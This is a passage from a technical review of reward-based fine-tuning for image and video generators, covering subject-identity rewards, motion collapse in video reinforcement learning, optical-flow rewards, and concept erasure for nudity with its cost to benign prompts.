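where $e_{jk}$ is the similarity between face $j$ and reference $k$. Suppose the generator draws two people with the same blended face, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to both references. The matched and unmatched sums are equal, so the reward is 0. Two distinct faces, each with 0.7 for its own reference and 0.1 for the other, earn $(1.4 - 0.2)/4 = 0.3$.

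Cheng and colleagues backpropagated this reward through a single denoising step and kept the ordinary pretraining loss on target pictures of the same people in other settings. That loss probably limits copying. On images with several subjects, face similarity rose from 31.8 to 69.1 on a 100-point scale for UNO, and from 40.8 to 71.6 for OmniGen2, another open generator. Rewarding each face without the matching raised UNO's similarity nearly as much, to 65.2, but left the faces harder to tell apart.

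These tests did not score prompt following. A second benchmark did, but Cheng and colleagues report only its overall grade, the geometric mean of prompt following and subject consistency. UNO's grade rose from 4.71 to 5.34, and OmniGen2's went from 7.18 to 7.16. The mean can stay the same when one score rises and the other falls. For example, 8.0 for prompt following and 6.4 for subject consistency give about the same mean as 7.3 and 7.0. The only other evidence on prompt following is a user study in which people ranked outputs on this and other qualities and preferred the trained versions to both base models. The paper does not measure copying, so some of the gain in face similarity may come from faces copied from the reference images.

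Wang, Wei and colleagues built safeguards against copying into the reward. A detector crops each subject from the output and from its reference, and the subject reward is the average DINO similarity over the pairs of crops. When they used this reward alone, the model tended to copy and paste. They therefore gave it a weight of 0.4 and added a grade for following the instruction, also at 0.4, and HPSv3 at 0.2. (*DreamVAR* had a simpler design of this kind in 2026, a weighted sum of segmented subject similarity and CLIPScore.)

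GRPO training raised the prompt-following score from 0.712 to 0.783 and the subject-consistency score from 0.559 to 0.673. The grader, Qwen2.5-VL, had also supplied the instruction reward during training, so the 0.071 gain in prompt following may partly reflect that model's biases. In a separate study, five people ranked outputs for 100 prompts and placed PSR first on both measures. It led the next model by 0.92 to 0.74 on subject consistency, but only by 0.80 to 0.76 on prompt following. The study compared PSR with other published models, not with the model before GRPO, so it doesn't show how much GRPO contributed. The copying appears only in example images, with no rate given for the model before or after GRPO.

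### Conflict inside the prompt

Part of the conflict can arise before any reward is applied. *Disentangling to Re-couple* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the words "a duck toy" make FLUX.1 Kontext draw a generic duck toy with the wrong beak, even when the model is given a photograph of the right one. The prompt and the photograph both describe the subject, but the prompt is vaguer. Replacing the name with "this item" restored the likeness. Wang, Wei and colleagues likewise used pronouns in some of their training prompts so that the model would have to use the reference images.

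Using a pronoun for the subject can lead the model to place it unnaturally. When the prompt asked for "this item" in front of a city, without identifying it as a candle, the model left the candle hanging in mid-air, at the size and position it had in the photograph. Li, Deng and colleagues then used GRPO to repair such compositions. They trained their reward model on 25,000 pairs to score an original image above a version with a deliberately altered subject or an unnatural placement. They report higher scores than earlier methods for both prompt following, measured with CLIPScore, and subject identity.

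### Pulling towards the source image

Susladkar, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, leave the generator's weights alone and apply rewards while it edits an image. Strong rewards can make the edit drift away from the source, so each denoising step includes a pull back towards it:

$$g = -\lambda\,J^{\top}(\tilde z - z_0).$$

Here $z_0$ is the source image's latent, $\tilde z$ is the network's current estimate of the finished latent, and $J$ contains the derivatives of that estimate with respect to the noisy latent. The pull is the gradient of $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \tilde z - z_0\rVert^2$, so it grows with the distance from the source.

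Susladkar and colleagues found that the pull improved both preservation and text match. When they removed it from their system on Qwen Image, an open generator, the structural distance from the source rose from 7.64 to 9.56. The text-match score fell from 29.78 to 27.98 for the whole image and from 27.57 to 26.13 for the edited region.

This agreement probably depends on the task. Turning a white lantern into a wooden one leaves most of the picture unchanged, so staying near the source is part of following the instruction. Moving a sleeping dog from a sofa to a lake changes nearly everything except the dog. The pull acts on the whole latent, including the sofa, so here it would favour copying the source, as an identity reward does.

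## Image quality against motion in video

Training a video generator on a reward often reduces motion in its videos. The reward rises and single frames look better, but people in the videos stop walking and waves stop breaking. This motion collapse happens largely because still videos can easily score high.

### Why still videos score well

Developers often score a video by applying an image scorer such as HPSv3 to its frames separately and averaging the results. This method doesn't measure change between frames, but movement can lower the scores of individual frames, for example by blurring a waving hand or hiding half a face as the head turns. If ten frames of a woman walking score 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5, the video scores 6.7. A video that showed the best frame ten times would score 9.

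*LongCat-Video Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes a partial remedy, used in training an open video generator with 13.6 billion parameters. One of the training rewards averages only the best-scoring 30% of frames, so a video's score drops less when its content changes over time. The walking woman would then score 8.3, still less than the frozen video.

Measures of consistency favour still videos more directly. Warping error uses optical flow to shift each frame onto the next and measures the remaining difference. Other measures compare the frames' embeddings. A video of identical frames gets a perfect score on both.

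*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how scorers respond to lost motion. The test used 120 edited videos and three stiller copies of each, all the same length as the original. The first copy kept every second frame and the second kept every fourth, with each kept frame repeated to fill the gap. The third copy showed the first frame of the video throughout. The table gives the average scores and how often one of the stiller copies scored best. VideoAlign is a video scorer trained on human judgements, with separate scores for motion quality, text alignment and visual quality.

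| Measure | Original | Every 2nd frame | Every 4th frame | Frozen | Stiller copy scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Consistency of frame embeddings | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
| VideoAlign, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoAlign, text alignment | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |
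| VideoAlign, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |

Three of the four versions are stiller copies, so a random choice would pick a stiller copy 75% of the time. VideoAlign's overall score does no better than chance, and its motion-quality score clearly favours stillness. A combined reward for text match, similarity to the source video and consistency ranked a stiller copy highest in 97% of cases. When Li and colleagues removed the consistency part, this fell to 62%.

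In a study with 25 raters, people chose the original over the copy that kept every second frame in 96% of votes. Claude Opus 4.8, a general vision-language model, was less sensitive to the missing frames. On another set of edits, it gave the originals 5.29 out of 7, the copies with every second frame 5.38, and the frozen copies 3.71.

### How much motion training removes

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open text-to-video generator. Their method is a more general form of DiffusionNFT. It adds fresh noise to each of eight videos per prompt and minimises

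$$A\,\lVert v_\theta - v\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{anc}}\rVert^2.$$

Here $A$ is the video's advantage, $v$ is the velocity that leads from the video to the added noise, and $v_{\text{anc}}$ is a reference model's prediction. In DiffusionNFT, $\beta$ depends on the advantage. The main video runs used $\beta = 0$, so nothing kept the model close to its base model.

| Reward used in training | Dynamic Degree | VBench overall |
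|---|---|---|
| None, without guidance | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| None, with guidance | 65.28 | 83.10 |
| VideoAlign (all three scores) | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign text and motion + HPSv3 | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same + optical flow | 75.00 | 84.13 |

These Dynamic Degree scores are all multiples of 1/72, so each was probably computed from 72 videos. If so, only two of the 72 still moved after training on VideoAlign alone. The overall VBench score, which combines 16 measures, barely reflects this loss of motion. The model trained with HPSv3 scored more than four points higher overall than its unguided base while producing almost no motion.

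Training a video generator with HPSv3 as the only reward also reduces motion. In *GraftOOD* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026), three training methods raised the same generator's HPSv3 score from 4.70 to 5.11, 7.23 and 8.10. Dynamic Degree, a measure of motion, fell from 48.61 to 28.67, 14.24 and 4.86 respectively, so motion fell further as the reward rose. In the run with the least motion, the score from VisionReward, which was not used in training, rose from 1.26 to 5.11, so checking a held-out scorer like this one would not have revealed the collapse in motion.

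Li and colleagues found similar losses in video editing with their combined reward. In one experiment, they adjusted each video's starting noise without changing the editor's weights. They first matched the video's appearance to a reference edit, then raised the reward while capping its appearance parts, so that only the consistency part could improve. Motion fell by 55%, while CLIP's text-match score rose from 0.61 to 0.72. The experiment shows which changes raise the consistency score, but not how much motion ordinary training would remove.

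Li and colleagues also trained the weights of UniVideo, a video editor, by backpropagating the reward through the last denoising step. Text match again improved, but motion fell by 28% across all the videos and by 61% among those that had substantial motion to begin with. The 61% figure probably comes from very few videos, since the significance test on this group gave p = 0.016, the value for six successes out of six.

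Scoring noisy latents directly, without decoding each video, doesn't prevent the loss of motion. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B against a fixed scorer of this kind, with the pretraining loss as an anchor. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while Dynamic Degree, a measure of motion, fell from 68.06 to 27.78. Image quality also fell, from 67.91 to 64.23, but subject consistency rose from 96.35 to 97.59. The generator had moved to a kind of video that was absent from the scorer's training data but that the scorer still rated highly. It is unclear how much motion was lost early in training, because the paper gives Dynamic Degree at step 500 as 54.17 in one table and 67.06 in another.

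### Whether a motion-quality reward prevents collapse

Evidence conflicts on whether adding a reward for motion quality keeps videos from becoming static. According to *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, such a reward counteracts HPSv3's tendency to produce static videos. Choi and colleagues combined similar rewards for image quality, text alignment and motion quality, but Dynamic Degree still fell to 5.56. When Fu and colleagues trained on VideoAlign's motion-quality score alone, that score rose but Dynamic Degree fell.

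The scorer is the best-supported explanation for the collapse. Both studies that found a collapse used VideoAlign's motion-quality score, which favoured a stiller copy of a video in 98% of Li and colleagues' tests. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, this score rose from −0.34 to 0.47 as HPSv3 training removed almost all motion from the videos. Adding it to HPSv3 therefore further rewards the generator for producing still videos.

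LongCat's scorer started from VideoAlign, but its developers retrained it on their own annotations, using grayscale videos so that colour would not affect the score. Their guidelines for human evaluation list prolonged stillness as a motion fault. If the reward annotations followed the same rule, the retrained scorer would penalise frozen videos.

VideoAlign's score has a weak positive correlation with the amount of motion across different edited videos (0.15), but this can be misleading. When two versions of a video differ only in motion, the copy that keeps only every second frame scores higher 89% of the time. The second result matters more for GRPO and related methods because they compare videos made from the same prompt.

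The generator and the training settings may also contribute. LongCat is about ten times the size of Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, and its training includes a KL penalty, which Choi and colleagues' main runs lack. Li and colleagues found that the combined reward that cut UniVideo's motion raised CogVideoX-2b's motion by 19%. Training with a different scorer, VideoScore, cut motion in both generators, by 21% and 42%.

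The studies also measured motion differently. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* illustrates its claim with examples and a motion reward that rose during training, but a motion reward can rise while videos slow down, as it did for Fu and colleagues. Running LongCat's scorer in Choi and colleagues' setup and measuring optical flow would separate the scorer's effect from the generator's.

### Rewarding optical flow

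Choi and colleagues solved the problem in their own setup by rewarding movement itself. Their reward takes eight pairs of adjacent frames and estimates how far each pixel moves between them. For pair $k$, let $m_k$ be the average movement of the fastest 5% of pixels. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\min\Big(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\,1\Big), \qquad \tau = \frac{6\min(H,W)}{256},$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the frame. For their videos of 480 by 832 pixels, $\tau$ is 11.25 pixels. If the fastest pixels move 4.5 pixels in every pair, the reward is 0.4, and movement beyond 11.25 pixels earns nothing extra.

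Training with this reward raised Dynamic Degree to 75.00, but the reward and Dynamic Degree both use optical flow estimated by RAFT, so the score mainly shows that training increased what it rewarded. With 72 videos, the ten-point lead over the base model with guidance could also be due to chance. Subject consistency, which rose from 91.78 to 98.31, and smoothness, which stayed at about 98.4, are more informative. They suggest that the extra movement doesn't consist of shaking or deforming subjects.

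Fu and colleagues had less success with a RAFT-based reward. Adding it to HPSv3 slowed the decline in motion but did not stop it. The reward weights may explain the difference, since Choi and colleagues gave optical flow a weight of 0.7 and each of their two HPSv3 scores only 0.1. They also rewarded text alignment, which fell in Li and colleagues' test when videos lost motion.

### Why more motion is not better motion

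Like Dynamic Degree, an optical-flow reward counts camera shake as motion. A generator could therefore raise its reward by rotating each frame by a small random angle, even if nobody in the video moves. A difference of 1.3 degrees between two frames of 480 by 832 pixels moves the corners by about 11 pixels, almost enough for the full reward.

Deformation can have the same effect, because a limb's pixels move as it melts into the background. One of Fu and colleagues' methods reached a Dynamic Degree of 58.26, compared with 48.61 for the base model, but its video of a dinosaur and a kitten playing basketball shows the characters losing their shape.

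In a study by Li and colleagues, raters rejected motion that didn't fit the scene. They compared real edits with fakes made by moving the pixels of the first frame according to the motion in an unrelated video, and all their votes went to the real edits. In editing, how well the motion matches the source video is a better guide to quality than the amount of motion. A measure of this match had a correlation of 0.40 with human quality ratings, compared with −0.09 for the amount of motion.

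### A scorer with access to frame differences

Li and colleagues also built a scorer that can detect lost motion without simply rewarding more motion. They began with a vision-language model trained on human ratings of edited videos. A simple classifier using the model's internal features distinguished original videos from frozen ones with 96.2% accuracy. For copies that kept only every second or fourth frame, accuracy was 52.9%, about the same as guessing.

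They therefore gave the model the differences between frames as a separate input:

$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1} - x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is frame $t$ and the hyperbolic tangent limits large changes. If a video repeats each frame once, every other difference is exactly zero, so the pattern is easy to detect.

The scorer then learned to prefer original videos to copies with less motion and to copies with fake motion, made by randomly shifting and rotating each frame. Another term kept its scores close to the earlier model's so that it would still measure general quality. The table shows the results of leaving out each part.

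| Version | Detects copies with every 2nd frame | Rejects fake motion | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without fake-motion examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the quality term | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The complete scorer also detected kinds of lost motion that were not in its training data, such as a freeze in the middle of a video, in at least 91% of cases. It was less reliable on fakes with motion from an unrelated video, where it agreed with the human majority 77% of the time.

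Training on the new scorer left UniVideo's motion nearly unchanged (+1%), whereas training on the combined reward had cut it by 61%. UniVideo's text match did not improve, while the combined reward had raised it by 0.05. The new scorer prevented the loss of motion, but this run doesn't show that training on it makes edits better. On CogVideoX-2b, motion rose by 9% and text match by 0.02.

### Outside examples in the training group

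If all eight videos for a prompt are nearly still, comparing them teaches the generator little about movement. *GraftOOD* addresses this by replacing some of them with videos from stronger generators such as Seedance and Kling. For each of the model's own rollouts, the network learns to predict

$$v_{\text{old}} + A\,(v - v_{\text{old}}),$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the earlier network's prediction. For an outside video, $A$ is fixed at 1, so $v_{\text{old}}$ cancels and the network simply learns to imitate the video. Outside videos do not affect the advantages of the model's own rollouts.

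| Prompts with outside videos | Outside videos in group of 8 | Dynamic Degree | HPSv3 | VisionReward | VideoAlign motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | – | 48.61 | 4.70 | 1.26 | −0.34 |
| None | 0 | 4.86 | 8.10 | 5.11 | 0.47 |
| One sixth | 2 | 31.41 | 7.60 | 5.34 | 0.15 |
| One sixth | 4 | 44.41 | 7.32 | 5.08 | −0.07 |
| Half | 1 | 46.76 | 7.13 | 4.69 | −0.17 |
| Half | 4 | 48.68 | 6.68 | 3.97 | −0.25 |

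One sixth of the prompts had four outside videos each, which made up only one in twelve of all training videos. This was enough to recover most of the lost motion while keeping more than three quarters of the gain in HPSv3. Using more outside videos restored motion fully but lowered both quality scores. VideoAlign's motion-quality score fell for every trained model as Dynamic Degree rose, as expected of a scorer that rates still videos higher.

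Fu and colleagues report no run in which the model only imitated the outside videos, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on combining imitation with rewards. They also chose many of these videos for their high HPSv3 scores, which may help explain why HPSv3 fell so little.

### Stopping at a real video's score

Su and colleagues keep a latent scorer but change what the generator has to achieve. With an absolute target, a higher score is always better, so the generator can keep looking for faults in the scorer. CoRe, their method, compares each generated video with a real one for the same prompt, at the same noise level. The main part of the loss is

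$$\max\big(0,\ \ell(x_{\text{real}}) - \ell(x_{\text{gen}})\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the score. If the real video scores 1.2 and the generated one 0.5, the loss is 0.7. Once the generated video reaches 1.2, the loss is zero and this term stops changing the generator.

CoRe also updates the scorer ten times for each update of the generator, using the generator's latest videos. The scorer learns to rank good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones, such as static or unstable footage. Without the poor real videos, it could learn only to recognise generated videos. Two other terms keep the generator's features close to those of real videos and preserve what it learned in pretraining.

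Updating the scorer was not enough by itself to maintain motion. In a run with an absolute target and no feature term, Dynamic Degree was 89.67 at step 300, well above the base model's 68.06, but fell to 19.44 by step 750. CoRe reached 86.72 at step 600, but it used both a relative target and a feature term, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the relative target.

The average of six VBench scores rose from 81.38 to 84.05, but Dynamic Degree accounts for the whole gain. The average of the other five fell slightly, from 84.05 to 83.52, with subject consistency down from 96.35 to 92.89. Some loss of consistency is natural when a subject moves more, so this drop does not necessarily mean the videos look worse.

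### Likeness and motion in image-to-video generation

When a generator animates a photograph, an identity reward also discourages motion. Copying the reference earns the highest identity score in still images, and in this case the photograph is usually the first frame, so copying it means keeping the video still. Suppose a man turns his head and five frames have similarities to the photograph of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average is 0.8, while a video that repeats the photograph scores 1.0.

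Choi and colleagues' experiments with SkyReels-V1, an open image-to-video generator, give indirect evidence on this conflict. They used no identity reward, but they measured how well the subject matched the reference image. The training rewards covered text alignment, motion quality, image quality and optical flow. This version of the flow reward subtracts the median movement in each frame pair, which removes much of the effect of camera movement. The reward rises from 0 at 3 pixels to 1 at 5 and returns to 0 at 8, so very fast movement gets no reward.

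| Training | Subject match | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|
| None, without guidance | 91.50 | 64.63 |
| None, with guidance | 92.00 | 47.97 |
| DiffusionNFT | 96.97 | 47.56 |
| RAM | 97.03 | 51.22 |
| Velocity matching | 95.96 | 72.36 |

RAM is another method that trains on velocities. RAM and DiffusionNFT improved subject match the most, but RAM lost 13 points of motion compared with the unguided base and DiffusionNFT lost 17. Velocity matching used the same rewards and scored only about one point lower than them on subject match, yet it gained almost eight points of motion, so improving the likeness doesn't have to reduce motion.

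The result was less favourable at the generator's native resolution, where Choi and colleagues also changed the balance of the rewards. Dynamic Degree was 49.19 after training, higher than the base model's 38.62 with guidance but lower than its 54.10 without guidance.

An identity reward for video could stop rising once similarity reaches a threshold, as *DivRL*'s does for still images. The threshold could be based on how similar later frames are to the first frame in real videos of moving people.

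## Erasing unsafe concepts, and what benign prompts lose

Unlike the objectives discussed so far, safety requires the generator to get worse at something. A developer who uses concept erasure to remove nudity wants all harmless pictures to stay the same. Experiments regularly find that harmless pictures get worse too, by amounts that vary enormously between methods. Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, open models from 2022 that are much weaker than current generators, so the measured percentages are a poor guide to what a new model would lose.

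### How an edit to one concept moves others

Erasure can edit either a generator's text encoder or its denoiser. The text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, and the denoiser uses them at every step through its cross-attention layers, which connect words to regions of the picture.

ESD, a method from 2023, edits the denoiser. Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts the noise in a picture instead of a velocity. Write $\epsilon_0(c)$ for the base model's prediction when the prompt names the concept $c$, and $\epsilon_0(\varnothing)$ for its prediction with an empty prompt. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, set it out, ESD trains the model to respond to $c$ with

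$$\epsilon_0(\varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_0(c) - \epsilon_0(\varnothing)\big).$$

The difference in brackets is how naming the concept changes the prediction. Classifier-free guidance amplifies this change, and ESD reverses it. With $\eta = 0$ the model treats the word "nudity" like an empty prompt, and with $\eta = 1$ its prediction moves as far away from the concept as the base model's moved towards it.

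DES, from 2025, leaves the denoiser alone and retrains the text encoder. It moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts onto safe targets and turns the embedding of "nudity" itself towards a neutral vector. To protect harmless prompts $p_1, \dots, p_B$, methods of this kind usually add a loss such as

$$1 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\big(T_\theta(p_i),\,T_0(p_i)\big),$$

where $T_0$ is the original encoder and $T_\theta$ the edited one. This keeps each harmless prompt close to its old embedding.

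Some linear algebra shows why harmless prompts need this protection. A cross-attention layer multiplies a prompt's embedding $p$ by a matrix $W$. Suppose an edit has to shift the output for the target's embedding $p_e$ by a vector $d$. The smallest change to $W$ that does so is $d\,p_e^{\top}/\lVert p_e\rVert^2$, and it shifts the output for any other prompt by

$$d\;\frac{p_e \cdot p}{\lVert p_e\rVert^2}.$$

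If a prompt's embedding has the same length as the target's and a cosine of 0.8 with it, the prompt moves 80% as far as the target. Only prompts whose embeddings are at right angles to the target's stay where they were. Real erasure changes many layers over many steps, but the same overlap affects it. A protective loss acts directly only on the prompts that the developer included.

### What TIFA detects

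*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* measured the damage on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers generated one image for each of TIFA's 4,081 prompts and had a Qwen vision-language model answer 25,829 questions about the images. They computed FID and CLIPScore from 10,000 images of everyday scenes. To measure safety, they used a nudity detector to label images and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over four sets of adversarial prompts and one set of direct sexual prompts. The table ranks the methods by TIFA score, and its loss columns give the percentage drop from the base model. The GenEval column covers only four of the benchmark's six categories because the base model almost always fails the other two.

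| Method | Part edited | CLIPScore | FID | TIFA | TIFA loss | GenEval loss | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 26.5 | 17.23 | 76.3 | – | – | 67.6 |
| RECE | Denoiser | 26.0 | 17.51 | 74.8 | 2.0% | 7.6% | 18.1 |
| DES | Text encoder | 25.5 | 16.23 | 71.6 | 6.2% | 6.8% | 1.0 |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 24.6 | 21.69 | 69.9 | 8.4% | 23.2% | 2.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 23.9 | 20.67 | 63.1 | 17.3% | 10.9% | 0.4 |
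| MACE | Denoiser | 23.8 | 24.87 | 62.6 | 18.0% | 40.5% | 7.4 |
| SafeRCLIP | Text encoder | 22.4 | 32.31 | 60.7 | 20.4% | 35.0% | 35.1 |
| SafeCLIP | Text encoder | 22.3 | 33.40 | 60.1 | 21.2% | 35.7% | 38.1 |

DES improved FID and lowered CLIPScore by only one point, so the usual measures show almost no loss from making the model safe. TIFA, however, shows a loss of 6.2%, and the loss is uneven. Accuracy on questions about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1, while accuracy on spatial relations fell only from 52.9 to 51.7. CLIPScore stayed near 0.30 in every category, so it did not show that the loss was largest for food.

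CLIPScore, however, ranks all eight models in the same order as TIFA, so the word "illusion" is a little too strong for it. Its scores span only 4.2 points from the base model to SafeCLIP, so the one point that DES lost is nearly a quarter of the range. A developer who knew the scale would have noticed that something had gone wrong, though not where. FID is more misleading because it rates DES above the base model and AdvUnlearn above STEREO, even though STEREO scores almost seven points higher than AdvUnlearn on TIFA.

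A large loss of utility on benign prompts doesn't always make a model safe. SafeCLIP lost 21.2% on TIFA and still produced unsafe images for 38.1% of the test prompts, while AdvUnlearn lost 17.3% and produced them for only 0.4%. MACE lost 18.0% and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.4%. RECE lost only 2.0%, but its ASR was 18.1%. DES lost 6.2% and did better than STEREO, MACE and both versions of SafeCLIP on both TIFA and ASR, so the additional utility those four methods lost did not make them safer than DES.

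### Spread and neighbours

The paper suggests that the cause is a "semantic collapse" in the text encoder, in which harmless prompts move closer together and each prompt's neighbours change.

To measure the first, scale every prompt's embedding $z_i$ to length 1 and let $\bar z$ be their mean. The spread is

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i - \bar z\rVert^2 = 1 - \lVert \bar z\rVert^2.$$

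The spread is 0 if all the embeddings coincide and approaches 1 as they point in more varied directions. The spread ratio divides the edited encoder's spread by the original's, so a ratio below 1 means that editing has moved the prompt embeddings closer together. The denoiser then has less information to distinguish "three dogs" from "two dogs".

For the neighbours, take the $K$ prompts most similar to prompt $i$ in the original encoder, $N_i^{0}$, and in the edited one, $N_i^{\theta}$. Their overlap is

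$$J_i = \frac{|N_i^{0} \cap N_i^{\theta}|}{|N_i^{0} \cup N_i^{\theta}|}.$$

With $K = 5$, a prompt that keeps four of its five neighbours has an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, and one that keeps three has 3/7, or 0.43.

DES has a spread ratio of 0.80, compared with about 0.72 for AdvUnlearn, which lost far more accuracy on TIFA. Within DES, food prompts contracted most, to a ratio of 0.68. Across the TIFA categories, the loss of accuracy has a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap.

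These correlations are high, but they come from eleven categories under a single method, and food is an extreme point that strengthens both. They would also appear if DES changed some embeddings more than others and larger changes did more damage of every kind. Overlap explains little of the difference between methods, since AdvUnlearn's average of 0.50 is almost the same as DES's 0.52. The diagnosis can't apply to MACE, which edits the denoiser and leaves the text embeddings unchanged, yet still lost 18.0%.

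### Putting the geometry back

Intervening on the geometry gives better evidence than correlating it with the losses. The paper's method, SAGE, trains the encoder as DES does but adds two terms. The spread term is

$$\max(0,\; S_0 - S_\theta),$$

which penalises the encoder only when its spread falls below the original's. A version that also penalised expansion gave a higher ASR (2.4 against 1.1 on a smaller test set) and a lower CLIPScore.

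The neighbour term takes each harmless prompt's 15 nearest neighbours in the original encoder and computes the cosine similarity of every such pair before and after editing. It standardises both sets of similarities to mean 0 and variance 1, giving $\hat s_0$ and $\hat s_\theta$, and adds the loss

$$1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal K}\hat s_\theta(i,j)\,\hat s_0(i,j),$$

where $\mathcal K$ is the set of pairs. The average of the products is the correlation between the old similarities and the new ones, so the loss is zero when close prompts keep their relative distances. DES's own protective loss doesn't ensure this. It judges each prompt separately, and small independent shifts can still rearrange a neighbourhood.

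Restoring the old neighbourhoods is risky because the embeddings of some harmless prompts were originally close to that of "nudity". SAGE therefore adds the embedding of "nudity" to each edited embedding before computing the new similarities. Without this step, the average ASR rose from 1.1 to 4.3 on the smaller test set and from 2.8 to 14.0 on one adversarial set, while CLIPScore improved by only 0.1.

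| Terms added to DES | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0 |
| Spread | 74.5 | 26.2 | 15.74 | 1.1 |
| Neighbours | 76.0 | 26.2 | 15.99 | 1.7 |
| Both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2 |

SAGE recovered most of the lost accuracy, and food returned to 83.5. The neighbour term alone did slightly better on TIFA, coming within 0.3 points of the base model, but its ASR was slightly higher. That difference in ASR may not be real. When the researchers varied the number of neighbours, ASR was 3.8 with five, 1.1 with fifteen, 3.3 with twenty, 1.4 with fifty and 4.1 with seventy-five. These irregular changes look like chance variation between training runs, and they are larger than any difference in the last column. They also suggest that fifteen was partly a lucky choice.

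The ablation is strong evidence that most of DES's loss on benign prompts came from interference and not a real trade-off, since a different update removed the same content and kept the harmless skills. The evidence about the mechanism is weaker, because both terms hold the edited encoder closer to the original and the paper's ablations don't include a run that only increases the weight of DES's ordinary protective loss.

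SAGE's advantage held on 100 long prompts, averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o grading the outputs. The base model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES scored about a fifth lower than the base model, a much larger drop than on TIFA's short prompts.

The repair worked less well outside the main setting. On the slightly newer Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE lowered TIFA by 3.4 points and left an ASR of 12.2. On version 1.5, when the researchers erased violence and other unsafe categories along with nudity, CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 24.7 with DES and to 24.9 with SAGE. This broader erasure did more damage than removing nudity alone, and the two terms recovered very little of it. The researchers report no TIFA score for that experiment.

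### The harmless things that accompany the target

Benchmarks such as TIFA spread their questions over many subjects, so a severe loss on one subject may barely change the average. Kim and colleagues examined harmless things that usually appear in the same pictures as the erased concept, where damage is most likely. Examples include people in pictures of nudity, stars in Van Gogh's paintings, and fresh water in photographs of tench, a fish.

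They prompt the edited model for pictures of the accompanying thing. Their measure, the CARE score, is the share of these pictures that CLIP matches more closely to the right word than to the name of any of 80 everyday objects. The table shows the results for "person" after erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The ASR figures come from CCE, the adversarial test on which most of the methods did worst.

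| Method | CARE score for "person" | CLIPScore | ASR on CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.97 | 0.314 | 57% |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.293 | 62% |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.305 | 53% |
| RECE | 0.83 | 0.310 | 40% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.293 | 65% |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.291 | 20% |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.305 | 11% |

MACE and AdvUnlearn have the same CLIPScore, but after nudity is removed, MACE still generates people and AdvUnlearn mostly doesn't. Which benign concepts are lost also depends on the concept being removed. When MACE removed Van Gogh's style, its score for stars fell to 0.05.

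STEREO's 0.11 should be interpreted with care, because human annotators found that its pictures often contained figures, though so degraded that they were barely recognisable. Over all targets and methods, the CARE score had a correlation of 0.905 with the annotators' counts. A check with a different vision-language network, SigLIP, supports the score less well. Kim and colleagues claim that the order of the methods stays the same, but in their table AdvUnlearn has the highest SigLIP score, 0.80, against 0.47 for the unedited model. The human counts are therefore better evidence than the exact scores.

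ReCARE, the last row, is their own remedy. It starts from pictures of the target and uses CLIP to list the words that fit them best. The list mixes harmless company with words that are nearly synonyms of the target, so the method measures how much of each word's embedding $e_t$ lies at right angles to the target's embedding $e_c$:

$$r(e_t) = \lVert e_t\,(I - e_c e_c^{\top})\rVert.$$

For embeddings of length 1, a word with a cosine of 0.8 to the target has $r = 0.6$, and a synonym has $r$ near 0. ReCARE clusters the words, then discards the cluster with the lowest average $r$ as too close to the target and the one with the highest as irrelevant. It then prunes the rest more finely. Training keeps the denoiser's predictions for the remaining words the same as the base model's, and also uses those words as the starting point for what the model should draw instead of the target.

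Filtering the list matters for safety as well as retention. With the unfiltered list, the CARE score was 0.88 and the attack success rate on CCE was 27%, because the model was trained partly to preserve words for nudity. The complete ReCARE method took half an hour, compared with almost 22 hours for AdvUnlearn. The CARE score tests one word per target, and ReCARE trains the model to keep exactly that kind of word, so its lead probably overstates how well it preserves things not on the list.

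### How hard to push

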